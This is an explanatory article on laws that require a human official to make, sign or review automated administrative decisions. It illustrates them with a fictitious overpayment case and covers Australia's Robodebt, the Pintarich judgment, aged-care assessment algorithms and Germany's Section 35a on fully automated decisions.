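# Laws requiring a human official to make or sign administrative decisions

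## How an administrative decision is made and where the law puts a person

Governments decide who gets a pension, who pays a fine and who may build a garage. Officials once handled all such cases themselves. Computers now do much of the work, and in some fields all of it, from the first comparison of records to the letter in the post. Some laws limit this by requiring a human official to make the decision, to sign or approve it, or to review it if the person affected asks.

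These rules have different origins. Some are in statutes that predate computers and name an office-holder because only a person could have made the decision. More recent rules, found in data protection law or codes of administrative procedure, deal expressly with software. Constitutional guarantees of a fair hearing may add a further requirement. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared legal systems from Estonia to China and found some form of human supervision in every one, though the methods and strictness differ widely. The effect of a rule depends heavily on where in the process it places the person, and the process is easiest to follow through a single case.

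### One overpayment notice, step by step

A fictitious agency that pays unemployment benefit sends out 10,000 overpayment notices a week, telling people that they received too much and must pay it back. Without human checking, 4% of these notices, or 400 a week, are wrong because the person owes nothing or owes a different sum. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic and do not estimate any real agency's error rate.

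The process begins with a data match, in which software compares the agency's payments with wage records from the tax office. One woman drew benefit until the end of June, but the wage records show her starting a job on 1 May. She started on 1 July, and her employer typed the wrong month. So far the agency has only a discrepancy, and the woman's legal position is unchanged.

It changes with the decision, which establishes that she was overpaid by two months' benefit and must repay the excess. This finding of a debt is an administrative decision, meaning a ruling by a public authority that settles a person's rights or duties in one case.

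The authority then notifies the person of its decision. *The Administration and You* (2024), a Council of Europe handbook of administrative law principles, says the notice should give the reasons in law and fact and, if the decision goes against the person, the available remedies and their time limits. In most legal systems, a decision is valid before the person is properly notified but has no legal effect on her until then.

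Real notices often fall short of that standard. The inspector general (SSA OIG) of the US Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays old-age and disability benefits, checked a selection of them. SSA OIG's *Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayment Notices* (2026) reports that for 46% of the overpayments it reviewed, the agency had not issued a notice that complied with its own policy. Among the most common faults were leaving out how and when the overpayment arose, failing to explain the right to contest it, and giving wrong amounts and reasons.

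The woman can now object, and in the American system she would have 60 days from receiving the notice to ask for reconsideration, according to the Social Security Administration's *Help Us Shed Light on Overpayments* (2024). The agency assumes the notice arrives within five days of mailing, according to a legal aid guide from NLS (2026). Reconsideration is for people who, like her, dispute the debt or its size. People who accept the figures can instead ask the agency to forgive the debt. To qualify, they must be without fault, and repayment must either cause undue hardship or be unfair. If the agency refuses, they have another 60 days to request a hearing, according to OregonLawHelp. An administrative law judge, who is an adjudicator inside the executive branch, conducts the hearing.

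Depending on the law, collection may be under way in the meantime. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) usually begins with a notice requesting a full and immediate refund, according to SSA OIG's *Follow-up on Cost-benefit Analysis of Processing Low-dollar Overpayments* (2026). SSA OIG's *Processing Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayments* (2025) notes that agency policy still provides a due-process period for contesting the debt or asking for a lower rate of repayment. If a person no longer draws benefits, the agency can take the money from a federal tax refund or any later benefits, Illinois Legal Aid Online warns. Under the Council of Europe handbook, by contrast, an appeal suspends execution of the decision unless the law provides otherwise.

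The handbook also treats action that follows a decision as execution rather than a separate decision, but accepts that execution may require further decisions. Deducting a fixed monthly instalment fits as execution well enough, but choosing to seize someone's car fits less easily. A rule that requires a person's involvement in the original decision may or may not cover that choice.

In the last step, an independent judge examines what the agency did. Ferrari Zumbini's comparison, based on national reports, found no legal system that exempts machine-made decisions from judicial review. In practice, people may still be unable to challenge a highly technical decision because they cannot find out what went wrong with it. The woman in the example can tell what went wrong because she knows when she started work.

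The enforcement chain is the whole series of steps from finding the facts, through making the decision and giving notice of it, to collecting money or using force.

### How much choice the law leaves, and how much of the work software does

Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes once the facts are established. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defined it in much the same way. An official has discretion if the law allows them to let a debt go, but not if it requires them to demand repayment. The Social Security Administration, for example, exercises discretion when it gives up on a small debt because collecting it would probably cost more than it would bring in.

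A bound decision is one whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are established. If the statute obliges people to repay every sum they received without entitlement, the agency must ask the woman for the money, so its demand is a bound decision. The demand can still be wrong, because the law fixes the outcome for the true facts and the agency has the wrong starting date. Bound decisions are easier to program than other decisions, but bad data can make them just as wrong.

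German law also gives authorities a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) in some cases, which is the freedom to judge whether a case meets a vague legal condition, subject to only partial review by the courts. An examination board has this margin when it marks a candidate's oral examination. The margin differs from discretion, which concerns what to do once the conditions are met. Vague wording alone does not create a margin. For example, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that courts can review the term "prevailing public interest" and that it leads to a bound decision, although they consider algorithms incapable of applying it.

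A fully automated decision is one that an authority issues without any person considering the individual case. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, in the official text published by Gesetze Bayern, allows regional broadcasters to issue German broadcasting fee notices entirely by machine where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act contains the same condition.

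Decision support is software that scores, sorts or drafts while an official formally decides. In the fictitious agency, a program might rank the week's mismatches by probable size of debt and draft a letter for each, which an official would then accept, change or discard. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German law puts few obstacles in the way of such systems, but they also see a risk that officials will stop using their discretion and simply adopt the recommendation. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

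People still make choices when a decision is automated. Somebody at the agency had to decide how large a mismatch must be before the software opens a case, and that person made the choice once, for everyone, without seeing any files. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as discretion moving to an earlier stage, from the official with the case to the people who configure the system. Her example is a hospital waiting list, where the weights for age and severity of illness must be in the software before the first patient arrives. She concludes that the old division between bound and discretionary acts is no longer enough and proposes sorting decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. This is a persuasive description of how offices now work, but the old division still matters legally because some statutes make the permission to automate depend on it.

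### Four ways of putting a person in the chain

Legislators use four main techniques to keep a person involved, sometimes several in the same statute.

The oldest approach is to name an official as the decision-maker, which puts a person at the decision itself. Software may match the data and calculate the debt beforehand, and print and post the letter afterwards, but the official, or someone lawfully acting in the official's place, must personally conclude that the woman owes money. Statutes of this kind came under scrutiny in Australia after Robodebt, the country's automated welfare-debt scheme. Ferrari Zumbini reports that under a recent Italian variant, Law No 132/2025, an individual remains solely responsible for any administrative measure that involves AI.

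Many statutes give the power to decide to an authority and not to a human being. The Federal Administrative Court of Germany's *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026) notes that under the German definition an administrative act must come from an authority, "not necessarily from a civil servant". The court was discussing private bodies with public powers, such as district chimney sweeps, and not computers, but its reading shows that the general definition of an administrative act does not by itself guarantee a civil servant's involvement. Spain's Law 40/2015 goes further and expressly attributes an automated act to the public authority even though no civil servant took a direct part in it.

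A second technique is to require an official's signature or personal approval. This requirement applies between the decision and the notice, when a draft becomes official. Software can still find the facts, calculate the sum and write the reasons, but a person must approve the result. How much protection this gives depends on what the signer does before signing. A sign-off without real examination of the case is a nominal approval. A single official who signed all 10,000 notices in a forty-hour week would have about fourteen seconds for each, hardly enough to notice a wrong month in an employer's return.

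Legislators can also forbid decisions based solely on automated processing, as the European Union does, with exceptions, in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Such a ban also applies at the decision stage, but it doesn't designate who must decide. Agencies can still use machines to match, score and recommend, so long as a person has a real part in the result, so the ban in effect pushes them from full automation towards decision support. "Solely" is difficult to define because the law has to specify whether a decision still counts as solely automated if an official glances at a score before the notice goes out.

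The lightest technique is human review on request, a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision after the authority has issued it. It puts a person at the objection stage, so no official has to look at a case unless someone objects. Suppose one in ten people with a wrong notice asks for review. An official then sees 40 of the 400 weekly errors in the example, and the other 360 go on to collection. The technique also depends on the notice telling people about this right, and the American audit found that leaving it out was one of the common faults.

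Some versions allow human involvement earlier. The Council of Europe handbook recommends that people whose rights or interests are significantly at stake should be able to ask for a human to make or review the decision, and that the authority should tell them about the algorithm so that they can ask. For fines and other sanctions, it expects competent officials to be meaningfully involved before or after the decision, even if no one asks. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that German taxpayers can use a special section of the tax return to ask for an official to handle their case, which takes it out of full automation before any decision is made.

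### The order of the checks

The following questions, asked in order, help establish whether a notice requires a human official and whether one was involved. The inquiry continues after a "no" because a rule raised by a later question may still require an official.

1. Whom does the law name as decision-maker? The power may belong to a particular office-holder, to anyone acting under a delegation, or to the authority as a whole.
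2. Does the decision involve discretion or a margin of assessment? If it does, full automation may be unlawful even where the statute names only an authority.
3. Does a general ban on solely automated decisions apply? The answer turns on the effect of the notice on the person, on the part that software played, and on any exceptions.
4. Does fair procedure demand a person? A constitution or the general law may entitle the woman to a hearing before someone who can listen to her account of when she started work, whatever the benefit statute provides.
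5. Does the law require a signature or personal approval? If so, it matters whether a printed name or an electronic mark will do, and whether one approval can cover a batch.
6. Did the official really decide? Time per case, access to the file and the override rate, meaning the share of machine outputs that the responsible officials change, are evidence on this point.
7. Can the requirement be waived? A waiver, in this context, is any lawful way of setting the human requirement aside, such as repeal, an exception or the person's consent; it has nothing to do with forgiving the debt.
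8. Who acts at the later steps? Even if an official properly made the decision, software may go on to withhold benefits or take a tax refund, and the law may require a separate official with the power to stop it.

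## Who the statute names as decision-maker: Australia before and after Robodebt

Australian Acts usually give a power to a particular office-holder. For example, the Secretary of a department may decide that someone owes a debt, and the Commissioner of Taxation may let a taxpayer off an interest charge. No Secretary can decide thousands of cases a week, so the Acts allow office-holders to delegate, and in practice a much more junior official exercises the power. A computer program holds no office and cannot receive an ordinary delegation. It can use the power only if an Act allows it, so the first check starts with the wording of the statute.

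Much of what software does in an agency needs no authority in legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives the example of a system that allocates incoming correspondence. Matching wage records and printing notices don't need it either. But if the statute assigns a finding of debt to the Secretary, either an official with a delegation must make the finding or the agency needs a clause that lets a computer make it.

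### Clauses that turn a computer's output into an official's decision

Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, in force since 2001, the "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions", in the words of the Attorney-General's Department. The section treats the program's decisions as the Secretary's own. Each is a deemed decision, meaning an outcome that a statute treats as an official's decision although no official made it.

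The department's lawyers searched the statute book and found 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise automated decisions, in fields that include migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Most clauses refer to a "computer program", but the Passports Act refers to methods "including technologies" and one set of election rules to "electronic means". Some clauses cover only specified decisions. Others cover every decision under the Act, and some of these also cover any other administrative action, such as investigating a matter. An agency therefore has to check that a clause exists and that it covers the step the agency wants to automate. For example, a clause limited to decisions about entitlement would not obviously let a program decide to recover a debt from later payments.

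Safeguards vary just as much. Older clauses often only authorise the use of a computer, while newer ones add duties. For example, a 2024 Act on a register of text-message senders requires the regulator to publish that it uses automation and for which provisions. Many Acts allow a senior official or delegate to replace the computer's decision, but most do not require anyone to do so when they discover an error, and most do not specify when the new decision takes effect.

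A clause like section 6A governs only who may decide. It does not loosen the conditions Parliament attached to the power, and the consultation paper accepts that the ordinary requirements of administrative law apply to a machine's decision as they do to a person's. If the Act allows the Secretary to demand repayment only of money a person owes, the woman with the mistyped starting date has the same objection to a deemed decision as to one made by an official.

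### Pintarich: a letter without a decision behind it

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court considered a computer-produced letter to which no clause of this kind applied. Mr Pintarich owed tax and an interest charge that the tax office had the power to cancel. In December 2014 he received a letter in the name of a deputy commissioner. It gave a payout figure of about A$839,000, said that the figure included the interest charge, and set a payment date at the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest.

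A tax officer had produced the letter by entering details into a bulk-mail template. He gave evidence that he had never decided to cancel the interest and that the letter did not reflect what he had in mind. Pintarich argued that the letter was itself the decision, and anyone reading it would have thought so.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody with power to cancel the interest had concluded that they should. There was therefore no decision to enforce, and the tax office remained free to consider the interest afresh.

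Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies handed more of their work to automated systems, some of which involve no human mental process. He also objected that the majority's test would let an agency disown a letter that looked in every way like a decision by pointing to what its officer had privately thought or failed to think. The High Court refused leave to appeal later that year, so the majority's test stands.

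The dissent identifies the test's weakness for recipients, who can read a letter but cannot know whether an official reached the conclusion it expresses. The majority's reading, however, respects the fact that the statute gave the power to a person. If any letter sent out counted as a decision, a template error could cancel debts that no official had considered, and naming an office-holder in the Act would mean little.

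Suppose the fictitious agency uses a faulty template and sends the woman a letter saying it has forgiven her debt, and she spends the money she had set aside. Under *Pintarich*, she cannot enforce the letter if no official had decided to forgive the debt. Australian courts are also very reluctant to hold an agency to a mistaken promise about a statutory power. She can ask the agency to make a real decision on forgiving the debt, and challenge that decision if it goes against her. She can also complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, or apply for compensation for defective administration, which is discretionary.

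The test can also work against an agency. If a program alone concludes that the woman owes money, and no clause authorises it to, she can argue that nobody has decided that she has a debt. This is a good defence to a demand for payment, but it may make an ordinary appeal harder, since many rights of review apply only to a "decision". A clause like section 6A removes most of the difficulty for both sides, because the program's conclusion then counts as a decision under the statute, regardless of anyone's state of mind. Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automation, occurred in the field covered by section 6A, where the authority to automate already existed.

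### What officials stopped doing under Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Like the fictitious agency, it started with a mismatch between benefit records and tax records. The tax office usually held one income figure for a whole year or period of employment, but the benefit depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. To estimate those earnings, the scheme used income averaging, which spreads the total evenly over the period.

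Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone whose earnings vary. For example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then draws unemployment benefit for the next 13, when he earns nothing and truthfully reports no income. His A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit.

Before the scheme, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch like this would normally investigate it. The officer could contact the person, ask for payslips, and use legal powers to obtain records from an employer or bank. Averaging was a fallback. From 2016 the government moved the work online and made recipients responsible for finding the evidence. The system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure on a website. If the person did not respond, or confirmed the annual total without entering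 each fortnight's pay, the system averaged the figure and calculated a debt. The number of such interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to roughly 20,000 a week at the peak, a rate the department could not have reached with officers collecting payslips.

The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act made the benefit depend on what a person earned in a particular fortnight, which an average does not prove. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. The court declared that the material behind her debt could not support the conclusion that she owed it. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy put the unlawful claims at at least A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people.

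Section 6A already allowed a computer to make the Secretary's decisions, and Robodebt would have had the same defect if an official had signed each letter.

### Whether a human sign-off would have stopped it

There is good evidence that a signature alone would have changed little. In the scheme's first year, before the online system opened, compliance officers handled the cases themselves and averaged income because their instructions required it, so those debts had the same flaw as the later ones. An officer who checked the man's file against the instructions would have found the division by 26 correct and approved the demand. A careful reader has some chance of noticing the wrong notices in the fictitious agency because they are errors of fact in single files, whereas Robodebt's error was in the rule that everyone was applying.

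Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could remake agencies' decisions, set aside individual debts for the same reason. The government neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its practice, and the scheme ran for more than two further years. Unlike the compliance officers, tribunal members could ask whether the rule was lawful and refuse to apply it, but each ruling bound the department only in that case.

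Investigating each mismatch, as officers did before Robodebt, would have protected people more than a sign-off. An officer who obtained payslips replaced the average with real figures, which corrected the legal defect in that case even if the officer was unaware of it. That protection came from a duty to gather evidence, which a law that only requires an official's name on the notice does not impose. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme considered human intervention one of the most effective safeguards against the failure of automated systems. This is plausible for faulty data and code, but much less so for a wrong legal premise that the agency's leadership has adopted and put into the staff's instructions.

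The Targeted Compliance Framework, a later failure in the same field, shows where a person would have mattered. It penalises jobseekers who miss required activities and can end in the loss of their payments. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but the largely automated system ran for over two years without a matching update, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* traced why the change had never reached the responsible department's policies and processes, and, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*, found the cancellations under the amended section unlawful. Section 6A could treat the program's output as the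 Secretary's decision, but it could not supply the consideration of each case that the statute required.

### The royal commission's recommendations and the slow reform

The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Two of its recommendations deal with automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission said the government should consider legislation for a consistent legal framework. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission said the government should consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation would require a human official to make the decision.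 Recommendation 17.1 relies on openness and later review, and so mostly on people finding out that something is wrong and objecting.

The government agreed to consider both recommendations, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 until 15 January 2025. Its consultation paper gives the government's reasons for wanting a general framework. Parliament had added the existing clauses one at a time over more than two decades, so they were inconsistent, and the royal commission had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach. The clauses often left it unclear whether they covered only decisions or other official actions too. A general law could give agencies clear authority to automate, apply the same safeguards everywhere, and fit with parallel reforms of privacy and AI rules. The existing clauses would stay in force in the meantime.

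The paper sets out several ways to involve a person. One is to refer a case to an official when the facts do not fit the programmed rules. That would not help the woman in the example, because her employer's return fits the rules but is wrong. Another is to let the computer make only favourable decisions and send every potentially adverse one to an official. Since every overpayment notice is adverse, the fictitious agency would have to send all 10,000 a week to its staff. The paper objects that, where the law leaves no discretion, referral adds cost and delay and may not change the outcome. That is true when the facts are right, but in the 400 cases a week where they are wrong, an official who checked them would change the outcome.

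A third option is to give officials a power to replace the computer's decision with their own. The department asks whether they should be able to use it only when the computer's decision is incorrect, also when that decision is lawful but another would be preferable, or only when the new outcome favours the person. The first version would be enough for bound decisions, because they have only one right answer. If a computer recommends an outcome and a person signs it without significant analysis, the paper classes the process as merely "contributing" to the decision, although it adds that some such automation may deserve the full safeguards. Without that addition, an agency could avoid the framework by having an official nominally approve the computer's recommendations.

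In July 2026 the government announced a move, led by the Attorney-General, to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. But The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, published after a rival bill reached parliament in September, still said the government had not committed to introducing safeguards.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced that rival, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, on 7 September. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains the main features: agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, people would have to supervise high-risk decisions and be able to overrule the system, and anyone affected could obtain a quick and real review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026),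 a page on an independent parliamentary tracking site, carries a machine-written summary with more detail:

- The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise and would not itself authorise any.
- It would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions.
- Agencies would have to assess the risks before they automate, and give affected people notice and a meaningful explanation.
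- High-risk systems would need a human override, and existing avenues of review would remain.
- A public register would list the systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would review and audit them.

The bill would leave section 6A and similar provisions in place but put conditions on their use. Its ban on automating discretion comes closest to requiring a human decision-maker. An override is weaker because it lets an official change a result but doesn't oblige anyone to review it. If the fictitious agency's notices counted as high-risk, an official could correct the woman's notice, but probably only after she had complained. For Robodebt, the explanation and the outside audit might have mattered more than the override, since any welfare lawyer would have seen the flaw in a published description of income averaging.

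Bills from members outside the government rarely pass without its support. In late November 2026, OPAX still listed Chaney's bill as before parliament, with no recorded vote and no progress since its second reading opened on the day she introduced it. By then, debate had shifted to a system in which an official formally makes the decision.

### Aged care and disability: officials who cannot change the result

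Since 1 November 2025, assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool to assess older Australians who want publicly funded help at home. An assessor visits and records the person's answers to a set of questions, and an algorithm turns them into a classification that determines the level of funding. According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the department understood that human delegates approve access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and decide the classification under section 78. On the first check, then, the statute gives these decisions to a person.

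According to the same papers, assessors "must" accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. They could override it only to recommend certain other services, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The department justified this by reading section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules as prescribing the criteria for each classification so tightly that a delegate could not approve a different one. The prepared answer for staff to the statement "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" was that assessors still use that judgement when they fill in the tool, and that the algorithm allocates money consistently because it draws on more than 22,000 assessments. The department also said it would monitor overrides through its contracts with the organisations that employ the assessors.

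In effect, the rules have made the classification a bound decision, which the official can influence only through the facts entered in the form. There are respectable reasons for this, since two people with the same needs should not receive different funding because one had a generous assessor, and a common rule makes a limited budget easier to share out. But an official explained in an internal email of October 2025 that the rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm and omit the equations for the third, which adjusts for complicating factors. A delegate who applies the result therefore relies partly on a calculation that is not in the published law.

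The 22,000 assessments are also weaker support than the department's answer suggests. They come from a 2023 trial held to collect data for a classification system. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data for the department and stressed that its opinion took account of the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision. The firm wrote that assessing whether the system would work well enough to remove that person was outside its task. The trial therefore gave the department a reason to build the algorithm but did not settle whether anyone should be able to overrule it.

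Opposition grew through 2026. In February, Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). In April, the Ombudsman announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it and called human oversight essential (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

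A dissatisfied person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a classification. Figures in the Aged Care Guide, a consumer publication, show that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 were found to have no legal standing. People who ask for review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the 59% is a poor guide to the overall error rate. The changes are compatible with the department's reading of the rules, since a reviewer can correct the answers in the form and get a new classification without overriding the algorithm.

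The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The official who wrote the internal email a year earlier had said the algorithm was not a black box, meaning that experts could examine it if they had the equations. Both descriptions can be true, because even a simple formula is opaque to people who have not seen it. The department published information about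 the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. It defended standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently and fairly, and cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

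The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Kate Chaney MP objects that the government's fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, has introduced a separate bill to restore the human override. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law to allow overrides, in its interim report in November.

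The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people, raises similar concerns. Chaney's policy paper of March 2026, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, cites reports that the scheme also calculates support packages in a way that no human decision-maker can override. In her speech on the bill, quoted by The Medical Republic, she said that the government was introducing automated tools to determine whether a person is eligible for the scheme and then how much support they receive. As with aged care, the first check on these tools has to cover the rules made under the Act as well as the official the Act names, because those rules may leave that official with only one result to approve.

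## Whether the decision involves discretion: Germany's Section 35a

Many German statutes give a power to an authority as a whole rather than to a particular official, which often leaves room for a machine to decide. German law instead limits full automation by the type of decision. Under Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 January 2017, an authority may issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The section, as printed in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, consists of that one sentence.

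The Act does not define "entirely". *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) describes automation as only partial if an official establishes the facts and a machine then applies the law to them. German law has provided for that since 1976. Automation is full when software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. A decision still counts as fully automated if an official corrects an address or posts the letter by hand, because the content of the decision stays the same. But if the software passes a case to an official who finishes it, the decision is no longer fully automated.

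The permission can be in an act of parliament, a regulation or a by-law, but an authority cannot grant it to itself in an internal guideline. Where the decisions are essential to people's fundamental rights, parliament must legislate. *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesverwaltungsverfahrensgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2020), a state government bill, contains a typical permission, one sentence that allows fully automated notices under the state's law on sharing revenue with municipalities. The state was already automating these notices when the bill supplied the legal basis.

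Each German state has its own administrative procedure law. In 2023 Ludwigs and Velling counted seven states with a copy of Section 35a, among them Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia, and six more that apply the federal Act by reference. Bremen and Thuringia had no such rule, and Ludwigs and Velling thought full automation was probably unlawful there until they passed one. Bavaria had a looser rule of its own.

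### Why the legislature drew the line at discretion

The reform began as a tax bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (2016), which provided for automated tax assessments. In the bill, the federal government justified the reform by citing new technology, economic globalisation and an ageing, shrinking population. In May 2016 the Bundestag's finance committee proposed adding Section 35a and a parallel rule for social benefits, to keep Germany's three codes of administrative procedure consistent.

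The committee was also settling an old argument, similar to the one that divided the Australian judges in *Pintarich*. Since the 1950s some German scholars had doubted that a machine's output could be an administrative decision, because a decision seemed to require an act of human will. Others replied that officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to software. The Baden-Württemberg government's bill similarly described the act of will as anticipated in the programming. Section 35a establishes that a machine's output can be an administrative decision. Unlike Australia's section 6A, it does not have to treat the output as an official's decision, because the decision counts as the authority's own.

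To explain why programming could anticipate the will behind a bound decision but not a discretionary one, the committee said that exercising discretion, like assessing an individual case, requires an act of human will. Ludwigs and Velling, who cite the administrative lawyer Braun Binder among others, trace this to the view that automated systems cannot do justice to the individual case. The distinction makes sense because a statute grants discretion so that somebody can choose with the particular case in view. When the law fixes the outcome, nothing is lost by deciding in advance, as long as the facts are right.

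Ludwigs and Velling identify four functions of the rule:

- It makes clear that fully automated administrative decisions exist in law.
- It limits them to bound decisions and warns legislators against going further.
- It reserves the choice of suitable procedures for legislators, so that an authority cannot decide on its own to automate.
- It protects legislators' freedom to change the law. Once software applies a statute, programmers have to build in every amendment, which can take considerable time, and only the legislature may accept that delay.

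The discretion condition binds authorities more tightly than it binds legislators. More specific statutes take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act, so a legislature can permit the automation of a particular discretionary decision, subject to the constitution. Ludwigs and Velling therefore say that the condition has "only" a warning function for legislators.

### The different test for tax and social benefits

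Section 35a does not apply to tax offices or social benefit agencies, which have their own procedural codes. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code lets tax offices make, correct and cancel assessments by machine, "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials", in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation. Section 31a of Social Code Book X uses nearly the same words for social benefits.

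Unlike Section 35a, both provisions authorise automation directly, so a tax office or benefit agency needs no further permission. They also set an open test instead of a fixed rule based on discretion. According to the finance committee's explanation of Section 31a, an official must handle the case if it involves discretion or a margin of assessment, or if automatic devices cannot apply the legal conditions to the facts. As written, the test for benefits therefore protects people in some cases where Section 35a does not, such as a bound decision that depends on a difficult legal term.

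The fictitious agency pays unemployment benefit, so in Germany it would come under Section 31a. If the law obliges it to reclaim every overpayment, it could issue its 10,000 weekly notices by machine, except in cases that gave reason for an official to step in. The wrong month in the woman's record is such a reason, but nothing in the data reveals it, so this open-ended test helps her only if the agency has some other way to find the error.

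### How a case reaches an official

The tax system sends cases to staff in three ways. A risk management system, which Section 88(5) of the Tax Code allows, flags returns that look unusual. Staff check some returns at random, and taxpayers can use the special section of the return to ask for an official.

When parliament was considering the reform, the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, summarised the plan as one in which staff would handle only the risky cases and machines would assess the rest, and welcomed it in principle. The plan loosened German authorities' duty to investigate the facts themselves, since tax offices could now take cost into account and consider groups of cases instead of single ones. *Modern Faces of the Principle of Public Investigation* (2020) presents the new model as a shock to a traditional duty with roots in the constitution. Brandt, in an expert statement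 to the Bundestag, saw more continuity. The courts had long allowed tax offices to assume that a return was correct and complete, and had required further inquiry only where doubts were obvious. The legal standard may indeed have changed little, but a risk system flags only what it was designed to detect, so it can miss something unexpected that an official reading the return could notice.

The trade union ver.di objected that the tax administration would not publish the criteria for its checks. The secrecy is reasonable because people who knew the thresholds could keep their claims just below them. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing which kinds of error the system lets through.

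Random checks are useful for those errors. If the fictitious agency checked 1% of its notices at random, officials would examine 100 a week and find about four wrong ones. That would help few of the 400 people affected, but the agency would learn that roughly 4% of all its notices were wrong. A request field would help less here than it does in tax, because taxpayers fill in a return before the assessment, whereas the woman may hear of the mismatch only when the notice arrives.

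Section 24(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses that problem. Since 2017 an authority that uses automatic devices has had to consider facts the person supplies that matter to the individual case and that the automated process would not discover. Section 31a imposes the same duty for social benefits. When the Baden-Württemberg government copied the rule, it explained that automated systems can take account of an unusual case only if somebody foresaw it when setting them up, so they risk getting unforeseen cases wrong. If the person makes a relevant statement, the authority must therefore take the case out of the automated process and check it. The case may then return to the automated process or stay with an official, depending on how much the information matters. The government added that not every individual remark has to trigger this check, because automation would otherwise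 save nothing.

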